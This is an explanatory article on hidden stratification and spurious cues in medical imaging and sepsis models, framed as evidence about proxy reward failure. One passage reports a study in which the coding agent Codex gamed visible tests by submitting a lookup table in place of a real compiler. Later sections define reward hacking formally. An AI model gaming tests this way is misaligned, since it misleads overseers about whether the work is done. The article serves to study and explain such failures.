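# Hidden stratification in medical AI as evidence about proxy reward failure

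## Labels, test scores and rewards as stand-ins for what is wanted

Hidden stratification is a problem in machine learning, best known from medical imaging, in which one label covers several kinds of case and a model handles some of them much worse than others. Because nobody labelled the kinds separately, the model's overall score can be excellent while the failure goes unnoticed. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020) and measured it in several collections of X-rays. AI safety researchers use different terms for a related problem, in which developers train a system to raise a measurable score and the score rises without improving the outcome they wanted.

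### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives a probability for each label on a list, such as 0.8 for "pneumonia". A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Radiology research has relied heavily on classifiers called convolutional neural networks. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains them for medical readers. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called kernels, across the image to pick out edges and outlines, and its later layers combine these into more complex patterns. The numbers in the kernels are set by training rather than by hand.

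Training requires images that already carry labels. For each image the network computes a probability, and a formula called the loss turns the mismatch between probability and label into a number. Under the common choice, cross-entropy, an image with the label "pneumonia" contributes −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to pneumonia. That comes to about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training lowers the average of these numbers over all n images:

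L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

An algorithm calculates which direction of change in each adjustable number w in the network would raise the loss, then moves w a small step the other way (w := w − α · ∂L/∂w, where α sets the size of the step). It repeats this over many small batches of images. The network can use any pattern of pixels that lowers the average loss, because nothing in the procedure refers to pneumonia as a disease.

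*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early system that illustrates the whole process, from labelling to testing. The team trained a 121-layer network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had labelled the images by extracting up to 14 findings from radiologists' written reports. For the pneumonia task, the team randomly divided the images into 98,637 for training, 6,351 for validation and 420 for testing, with no patient in more than one set. They kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on the validation set and measured its performance on the test set. Four radiologists relabelled the 420 test images.

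Because pneumonia was rare in the collection, the team weighted the loss so that the positive images counted as much in total as the negative ones. This weighting can only balance labeled groups, so every image within the pneumonia group still counted the same.

A random split also means that training and test images come from the same source, with the same equipment and clinical practices, so a regularity in one set will normally appear in the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call this kind of test internal validation in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. External validation uses people from a different place, period or setting.

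### Scoring a model on ten patients

Suppose a model estimates the probability of lung cancer for each of ten patients, and a doctor follows up everyone whose estimate is at least 0.5.

| Patient | Lung cancer? | Model's probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| B | yes | 0.90 | yes |
| C | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| D | yes | 0.30 | no |
| E | no | 0.60 | yes |
| F | no | 0.55 | yes |
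| G | no | 0.35 | no |
| H | no | 0.20 | no |
| I | no | 0.10 | no |
| J | no | 0.05 | no |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here four of six, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here three of five, or 60%. Lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity but reduce specificity, and raising it can do the reverse. At 0.25 the model would catch patient D, but it would also flag G, and specificity would drop to 50%.

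Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an example from Germany's public health institute about rapid coronavirus tests. With 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a positive result is correct 81.6% of the time when one person in ten is infected, and 2.0% of the time when five in ten thousand are. Doctors often get this wrong. By contrast, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, though it notes that the make-up of the population can shift them in practice.

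The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Patients A, B and C rank above all six healthy patients, which gives 18 correct pairs, and D ranks above only H, I and J, which adds three. The AUC is therefore 21/24, or about 0.88. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

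The AUC depends only on the order of a model's probabilities, so it can be high for a model that would be useless in clinical practice. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but every woman's estimated risk would then be at most 1%, well below the 10% at which surgeons often choose the more extensive operation.

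### What one label covers

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the set of labels chosen for a dataset its schema, and they point out that most medical schemas describe the variation among patients only coarsely. Their example is the label "lung cancer", which covers solid tumours and subsolid ones, which are fainter and hazier on a scan, whether they are near the centre of the chest or at the edge of the lung. These tumours differ in how they look and in what they mean for the patient. MURA, a public collection of X-rays of limbs and joints, has an even coarser schema with only two labels, "normal" and "abnormal", so a fracture, a bone tumour, a worn joint and a metal implant all get the same label.

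A subclass is a subgroup within one labelled class. Hidden stratification occurs when a labelled class contains unlabelled subclasses on which a model performs differently. Suppose that, among the invented patients, A, B and C have solid tumours, D has a subsolid one, and the schema does not distinguish the two types. The model finds every solid tumour but misses the subsolid one. Its AUC is 1.0 for solid tumours and 0.5, the same as chance, for the subsolid one, while the published figure would be 0.88. One patient is too few to judge a real model by, but the arithmetic is the same with thousands.

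The example also shows when the advice to treat sensitivity as stable fails. If the same model were used at a hospital where half the cancers were subsolid, and it performed on each type of cancer as it did in these ten patients, its sensitivity would fall from 75% to 50%. Epidemiologists have long known something similar as "spectrum effects".

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose several reasons why a model might do worse on one subclass. The subclass may be rare, its labels may be less accurate than the rest, or its visual signs may be subtle. The model may also rely on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the condition to be detected. For example, a model that calls any dog-like animal a wolf when there is snow in the picture will fail on wolves photographed on grass. In medicine, a model for detecting collapsed lungs performed far better on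 patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Because hidden stratification has several possible causes, finding a weak subgroup does not by itself show that the model relies on a spurious cue.

The term "hidden stratification" has been used a little more loosely since 2020. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which deals with finding subgroups when patient records are incomplete, stays close to the original sense, in which a model performs well on average but fails on clinically meaningful subsets. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) applies the term to any loss of performance that comes from image signal properties missing from clinical records, whether or not the affected images share a diagnosis.

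### Proxy rewards and what happens when systems optimise them

The safety vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. The intended objective is what the designers want from the system. The proxy reward is the measurable score they use in its place to train or select a model. Designers can rarely avoid using a proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that real tasks involve many goals that often conflict, so people use something easier to measure or optimise.

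An example from programming is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI coding agents large programming jobs and a set of tests they could see and run. It withheld a second set that combined the same features in more realistic ways. One job was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. The agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it selected programs by their scores on the visible tests.

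Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy reward and the intended objective that lets a model score well while doing the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. The visible tests do this with the two compilers, ranking the fake above the real one. Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards by design error. A proxy can include the right factors but weight them wrongly. It can measure a substitute concept, such as average traffic speed instead of commuting time. Or its scope can be too narrow, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

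Misspecification describes the score. Reward hacking describes what optimisation does with it: the proxy reward rises while the intended objective stalls or gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal treatment. Write J₁ for the true value of a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving, and J₂ for its value under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

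J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards avoids this condition only when the two rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. Nearly every usable proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, but the proof doesn't establish how often training finds the bad policy.

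In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain that people trust proxies because designers pick scores that correlate with the true reward under the ordinary behaviour they imagine. They therefore define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that some baseline policy produces. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than the baseline achieved. The related term defined by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming* requires only that the system satisfy the letter of the objective without achieving the intended outcome.

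### Where the two vocabularies meet

A medical classifier is meant to benefit patients, for example by finding collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet. Developers cannot train on that benefit directly, because it comes later, if at all, and depends on what doctors do with the result. Instead, they train on the average loss over labelled images, select a version by its loss on the validation set, and report a headline test score, usually an AUC. The average loss and the headline score are both proxies for clinical benefit, and people use them because they correlate with it reasonably well over ordinary cases.

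The average loss and the AUC also ignore how much harm each mistake does. Apart from any weighting by label, the average loss counts each image equally, so a subclass that makes up 5% of the positive images gets 5% of the weight within that class, however dangerous it is to miss. In the ovarian case, choosing a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour that gets the right one. The AUC doesn't reflect that judgement because it measures only how well the model ranks cases by probability. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that good statistical performance is not enough to decide whether to use a model in practice.

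Zhao and colleagues wrote hidden tests for coding agents that checked for something the visible tests did not. Medical developers usually lack such a test, because their test set is a random sample of the same collection as the training data, labelled with the same schema. A cue that lowers the training loss will therefore generally raise the test score too. External validation helps if the cue is absent at the new site or is related differently to the label there, but if the new labels are equally coarse, they can still hide a subclass on which the model fails.

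Some writers already apply AI safety terms to medical classifiers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that reward hacking requires only that one measure stand in for another, not that the system be trained by reinforcement learning, and cites a pneumonia classifier trained on ordinary labels. Others might prefer the term goal misgeneralization, which describes a system learning an unintended rule from correct feedback.

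A failing proxy is hard to notice because the score everyone watches looks fine. Medical imaging offers an unusual way around this, since a radiologist can go back to the test images, add the missing label, and recompute the score. Researchers have done this in a handful of well-documented cases. What do these cases show about how to catch other failing proxies?

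## The chest drain case: how a high average hides a failing subgroup

The best-documented case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Without prompt treatment, it can become a life-threatening tension pneumothorax, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*. Doctors treat many cases with a chest drain, a tube that passes through the chest wall and lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on later X-rays. A patient with a drain is already being treated, so software that looks for collapsed lungs can do the most good for patients without one.

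Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that the researcher John Zech had trained to reproduce CheXNet on the same collection of X-rays, ChestX-ray14. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to what CheXNet's developers had reported, so by the usual measure the copy worked. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then noticed while reviewing its mistakes that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and went on to label the pneumothorax cases in the test set as drained or undrained. The team recomputed the scores for each subclass:

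| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The threshold in the last column is so low that the model also flagged half of the people without a pneumothorax. It still missed 15% of the undrained cases, compared with 1% of the drained ones. Drained cases made up 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set.

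Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report a positive predictive value of 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without. It is unclear whether these figures describe the model or the collection's software-generated labels. If they describe the model, four in ten of its pneumothorax predictions for cases without drains were wrong. If they describe the labels, four in ten of the drain-free images labelled "pneumothorax" did not show one, which would considerably affect what the AUCs mean.

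The test set had no obvious fault. Its images came from ordinary hospital practice, and most of the patients with a pneumothorax had already been treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues can therefore easily imagine a regulator approving such a model on the overall result alone.

### How the average hides the gap

Some invented numbers make the mechanism plain. Take 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax, 800 with drains and 200 without. A model finds 95% of the drained cases, which is 760, and 50% of the undrained ones, which is 100. Its overall sensitivity is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. In general, if w is the share of cases with a drain, and s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities with and without one, then

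overall sensitivity = w · s₁ + (1 − w) · s₂.

Now a hospital installs the model in its emergency department to check new arrivals, of whom only 5% have drains. The overall sensitivity becomes 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 50%, or about 52%. As in the lung cancer example, only the mix of patients has changed.

The average can also mislead a developer choosing between models. Suppose a second model finds 97% of the drained cases and 45% of the undrained ones. It finds 776 + 90 = 866 of the original 1,000 patients, so its average is 0.6 percentage points higher than the first model's, but it misses ten more untreated patients. Because there are four drained cases for every undrained one, a one-point gain on the drained cases raises the average more than a three-point loss on the undrained cases lowers it.

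AUCs average in the same way, provided that both subclasses are compared with the same set of images without the disease. But the published figures do not fit the published 80% share. Weights of 80% and 20% would give an AUC of 0.906, not 0.87, and the sensitivities in the table would average 96%, not 94%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, but a different share of drained images may explain it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,692 drained and 973 undrained pneumothorax images in the test portion of the same collection. That is a share of 63%, which would give an AUC of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 94%, both close to the published values. This is a guess, because the two teams used different drain labels and may have used different test images. The mismatch does not affect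 the gap between 0.94 and 0.77, because each of those scores comes from its own subclass.

Equal averages can also hide very different mistakes. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, a blog post about their findings, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a doctor and a program that each find 95% of cancers. In their example, 5% of cancers are a rare, aggressive type that kills quickly if treated late. The program could score 95% by finding every ordinary cancer and missing every aggressive one. Doctors spend a disproportionate amount of training on the aggressive type and have a low threshold for suspecting it, so they tend to make their mistakes on milder cases.

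### Four possible causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four causes of poor performance on a subclass. A rare subclass adds little to the average loss, so the network can get it wrong and still keep that average low. Poor labels turn part of the training signal into noise. When one subclass has subtler features than the rest, ordinary training tends to produce a model that does well on the easy cases. A model that relies on a spurious cue has less information to use when the cue is missing.

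To test the effects of rarity and poor labels under controlled conditions, the team used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small images of animals, objects and scenes. It has 20 broad classes, such as marine mammals, each with five equally common subclasses, such as dolphins. The team trained a network on only the broad labels, then measured its accuracy on each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 percentage points below the average for its class.

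Some of that spread could be luck, since any small set of images will score a little above or below the average. To check, the team shuffled the subclass labels within each broad class, making each "subclass" a random fifth of the images. The variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance can account for roughly a third of the original variance, and real differences between kinds of image for the rest.

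Next they damaged the training data for one subclass at a time. In one experiment they removed 75% of its training images. In another they kept all the images but gave 25% of them a random wrong label. The table shows the network's accuracy afterwards.

| Images tested | Original data | 75% of subclass removed | 25% of subclass mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| All marine mammals | 69% | 65% | 67% |
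| Mountains | 90% | 71% | 73% |
| All outdoor scenes | 87% | 82% | 82% |

Both subclasses began above the average for their class, and mountains ended well below it. The class averages changed much less. Dolphins are a fifth of the marine mammals, so a fall of 14 points on dolphins lowers the class average by only about three points. The other animals account for the small rest of the drop. If a subclass made up 5% of a medical class, the same fall would lower the average by 0.7 points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

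These experiments show that rarity and bad labels can each produce a weak subclass without a spurious cue. They did not test the other two causes. But rare subclasses are not always weak. In the team's limb X-rays, metal implants were uncommon but the model detected them best, probably because metal shows up so brightly.

### Why the drain result is hard to attribute to one cause

All four causes could apply to the undrained pneumothoraces. They were the less common subclass, they lacked the drain as a cue, and small pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them. Wang, Lin and colleagues provide some evidence on subtlety. They excluded every image with a drain from their data, and one of their two systems still found only 41% of small pneumothoraces, compared with 95% of large ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that subtlety may have widened the gap in their own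 results.

Label quality is a further complication. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) compared the original ChestX-ray14 labels with three later sets made by experts and found moderate agreement at best across the diseases. In this dataset, drains are easier to identify reliably than many of the diseases. Two team members without medical training studied some guidelines and marked the drains in about 3,500 pneumothorax images. A detector trained on their annotations scored an AUC of about 0.90 against a radiologist's drain labels.

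Bad labels could in principle account for most of the gap. Suppose that the figure of 0.60 does describe the labels, that the team used those labels uncorrected, and that the model ranked the mislabelled images no higher than other images without a pneumothorax. The mislabelled images would then have an AUC of 0.5, and the AUC on genuine undrained cases would be (0.77 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.6, or 0.95. The same correction for drained cases gives 0.99, so the gap would shrink from 0.17 to 0.04. This scenario is extreme, because patients wrongly labelled with a pneumothorax are probably sicker than average and the model would probably rank them higher than chance. Still, we can't tell from the gap between two AUCs alone how much of the failure comes from the drain, and a separate test is needed to find out whether undrained cases are simply harder.

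### Later studies with drain labels

Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a separate study by Majkowska and colleagues, whose model lost 13.2% of its sensitivity on data without chest tubes. More than 70% of the pneumothorax cases in that study had a chest tube. For *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), researchers trained a drain detector on X-rays from another hospital collection and used it to sort the ChestX-ray14 images by whether they showed a drain. The results closely matched those from 2020, even though software assigned the drain labels.

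Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful replication, reported in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. They trained new models on Stanford's CheXpert collection and built test sets that differed only in the pneumothorax cases. Each set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. Models trained on 24,000 images had these average AUCs:

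| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | CheXpert images | ChestX-ray14 images |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Here the mixed scores are close to the midpoint of the other two, as expected from the arithmetic. The gap between scores with and without drains was also larger on images from the hospital that had supplied no training data. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised both scores, but on CheXpert the gap only narrowed from about 0.10 to 0.08. The test favored any model that relied on drains, because every image with a drain also had a pneumothorax.

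Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller difference in MedCLIP, a model that learned from both X-rays and medical text. They kept its image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on top. The AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. But a model could rely heavily on drains and still show only a small gap in this test, because the team also sorted the images without a pneumothorax by drain. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't help a model tell the sick from the healthy within that group. The sorting was also unreliable. Software produced the drain labels for images without a pneumothorax, and it missed drains in three of the five such images that the team checked by eye.

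Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) report an exception in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* They tested a commercial system trained to recognise 124 separate findings, including drains. On 2,557 X-ray studies, its AUC for simple pneumothorax, the kind without tension, was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without drains. Its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.968, for patients who were not upright, and posture was the only one of the four features examined that the developers had not labelled for training. This fits the idea that detailed labels protect against hidden stratification, though a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. The study has limits: only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and most of the researchers worked for the company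 that sells the system, though co-author Oakden-Rayner did not. The result is good evidence that a drain gap can be avoided, but weaker evidence about what prevents it.

### When the average misleads at a new hospital

Testing a model at a hospital that supplied none of the training data, known as external validation, is an obvious safeguard, and developers have some reason to trust it. When researchers train many models and test them in a new setting, the models that were most accurate in the original setting are usually the most accurate in the new one too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Many have taken this to mean that spurious cues rarely reduce accuracy much in practice, since otherwise the models that exploited them best would do well in the original setting and badly elsewhere.

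Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT challenged that inference in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). They trained about 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the first four collections correlated with accuracy on the fifth at 0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The team then looked in the fifth collection for a large group of patients for whom the correlation was negative.

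Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table of which models got which images right. Each image i gets an adjustable weight sᵢ between 0 and 1, and an algorithm changes the weights step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ · (S − Σsᵢ)²

The first term is the correlation across models. The second is a penalty that keeps the number of selected images close to a chosen size S, and λ sets how strict it is. With S at 55,000, or 77% of the new collection, the correlation on the selected images was −0.60, so models that did better on the original data tended to do worse on these images.

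Two invented models show how a positive average can hide worse results for such a large group. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A at their home hospital, and both are then tested on 100 patients at a new one. In a group of 75 patients, A classifies 60 correctly and B classifies 57. In the other 25, A classifies 10 correctly and B classifies 20. B is therefore correct for 77 patients overall and A for 70, even though B is the worse choice for the group of 75.

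A search through 71,433 images for an unusual subset will tend to find one by chance, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of models to choose the images and a different set to measure the correlation. The reversal persisted when the two sets came from different families of network, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method selected something other than difficult cases. These controls show that the pattern holds for other models on the same images. None of them used new patients, so they don't show that it would recur at another hospital.

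The size of the effect is also easy to overstate. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article for MIT, quotes the senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets, across several collections of images and text, in which the correlation between models' scores on the original data and on the subset fell to about −0.3 or below. A negative correlation means that models with better scores on the original data tended to do worse on the subset. It does not mean that the top model came last, and it does not show how many extra patients the better-scoring models got wrong. In their conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the reassuring pattern "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of example.

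The MIT result is broader than the drain result because it concerns the choice among hundreds of models, but it is much harder to act on. A radiologist could describe the failing subclass in ChestX-ray14 as "no drain", and anyone could then count those patients and test models on them. The 55,000 images in the MIT result have no such simple description. Salaudeen and colleagues found that these images differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices, and that 68% of them had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of the full collection.

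## Other medical models that scored well through spurious cues

Researchers have traced other medical models' scores to cues less obvious than a chest drain, such as the make of the scanner or whether a doctor had already ordered a blood test. Most of the well-known cases date from 2018 to 2024, and later studies have complicated some of them.

### Hospitals and scanners

John Zech, whose copy of CheXNet led to the chest drain finding, also studied with colleagues whether pneumonia models work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*). They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ChestX-ray14 collection, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. A network they trained on both NIH and Mount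 Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

In the training data, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% from the NIH. A second network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images. A model could therefore improve its score substantially by giving everyone from Mount Sinai a higher probability of pneumonia. When the team ranked patients by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

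That figure follows from how AUC compares pairs of patients, one sick and one not. In about 74% of pairs, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so ranking by hospital gets them all right. In about 24%, both are from the same hospital, so ranking by hospital is right half the time. That gives 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Within a single hospital, where the cue doesn't help, the trained network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

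So the network did slightly better in Indiana than within either training hospital. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly indicates that the headline score was inflated, not that the model worked well at the training hospitals and failed elsewhere.

In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues tested whether the cue could also harm performance at a new hospital. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

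| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospitals grew less alike, the model's score rose on images from familiar hospitals and fell on images from outside. This is the study's clearest evidence that the cue displaced something useful. The Indiana scores are imprecise, though, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Having so few cases may also explain why two of the study's five main comparisons between familiar and outside hospitals found no significant fall.

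Removing the cue would be difficult. Some of it came from the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left and right, but on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough for the hospital-recognising network to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Training a model only on a hospital's own patients would not be enough either. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

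The angle of the X-ray can be a cue too, since staff often image the sickest patients in bed, from the front. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model that did better at outside hospitals after its developers trained it to ignore the angle.

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, which detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Other models identified the type of scanner almost perfectly from the same images, and often correctly predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The team then matched each fracture patient with a patient who had no fracture, making the pairs increasingly similar in other ways.

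| How the team chose the patients without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

When the two groups were matched on every recorded variable, the model did no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, which is all that most public datasets allow, would have revealed almost nothing.

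The model may have had little chance of detecting fractures, because Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the output to ten numbers. They also ran the matching test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, which used close-ups of the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier to pass, but a model with near-perfect scores under both conditions was probably detecting fractures.

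A recent fall does make a fracture more likely, but Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether a model should use such information depends on who reads its output. A system that works alone may as well use every clue. A radiologist, however, already knows about the fall and will count it twice if the model's score includes it without the radiologist's knowledge. In a simulation, combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model that handled them jointly reached 0.86.

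### Ink on the skin

Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole before they remove it, so ink tends to appear near moles they found suspicious. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues reported that ink could mislead a network trained to distinguish melanomas from benign moles. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the network rated several benign moles as more dangerous when they had markings beside them, and its specificity dropped significantly. Ink causes false alarms, some of which could lead to needless surgery, whereas a missing chest drain can lead a model to overlook disease.

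Whether ink matters also depends on what a model has to tell apart. The team that recounted the finding kept inked images in its own melanoma-only dataset, which included both invasive tumours and tumours confined to the outer skin. The team considered ink less of a problem because all the tumours needed surgery, but it acknowledged a theoretical risk if surgeons had outlined the more suspicious-looking ones.

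### Images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers needed X-rays quickly, and many took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. This is an extreme version of the pneumonia problem. When the split is complete, ranking images by source alone gives an AUC of 1.0.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined several models for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs, using techniques that show which image features drive a prediction. They concluded that the models relied on confounding features rather than signs of disease, and that models which looked accurate failed at new hospitals. They also cautioned that testing on outside data is not enough, because a shortcut may also work there.

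*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and that shortcut learning was a major reason. The models relied on cues such as the patient's position and text printed on the image.

Later work suggests that the fault lay in particular datasets more than in the task. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a set of "detective" networks, each sensitive to one possible cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the cue is present and a diagnostic model could exploit it. The detectives picked up differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.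 Those three collections could still contain cues for which no one had built a detective.

### Clinicians' own suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The software company Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model computes a risk score every few minutes from a patient's electronic record. That record includes what staff have already done for the patient, such as giving antibiotics, which the model used as one of its inputs.

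A warning has little value if it comes after a doctor has begun treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They used the same model throughout and varied only the cut-off time for its predictions. In the last row of the table, the cut-off is the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which helps to detect sepsis).

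| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% |

The usual test for such a model, shown in the middle row, is less strict than it looks, because in 85% of the sepsis cases staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient formally met the criteria. When the hours after those orders were excluded, the model did no better than chance.

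The model's use of clinicians' orders explains only part of the drop in AUC. Earlier predictions also use less data, and some patients may not yet have looked ill. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Under the same restriction, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the loss may therefore come from having to predict earlier.

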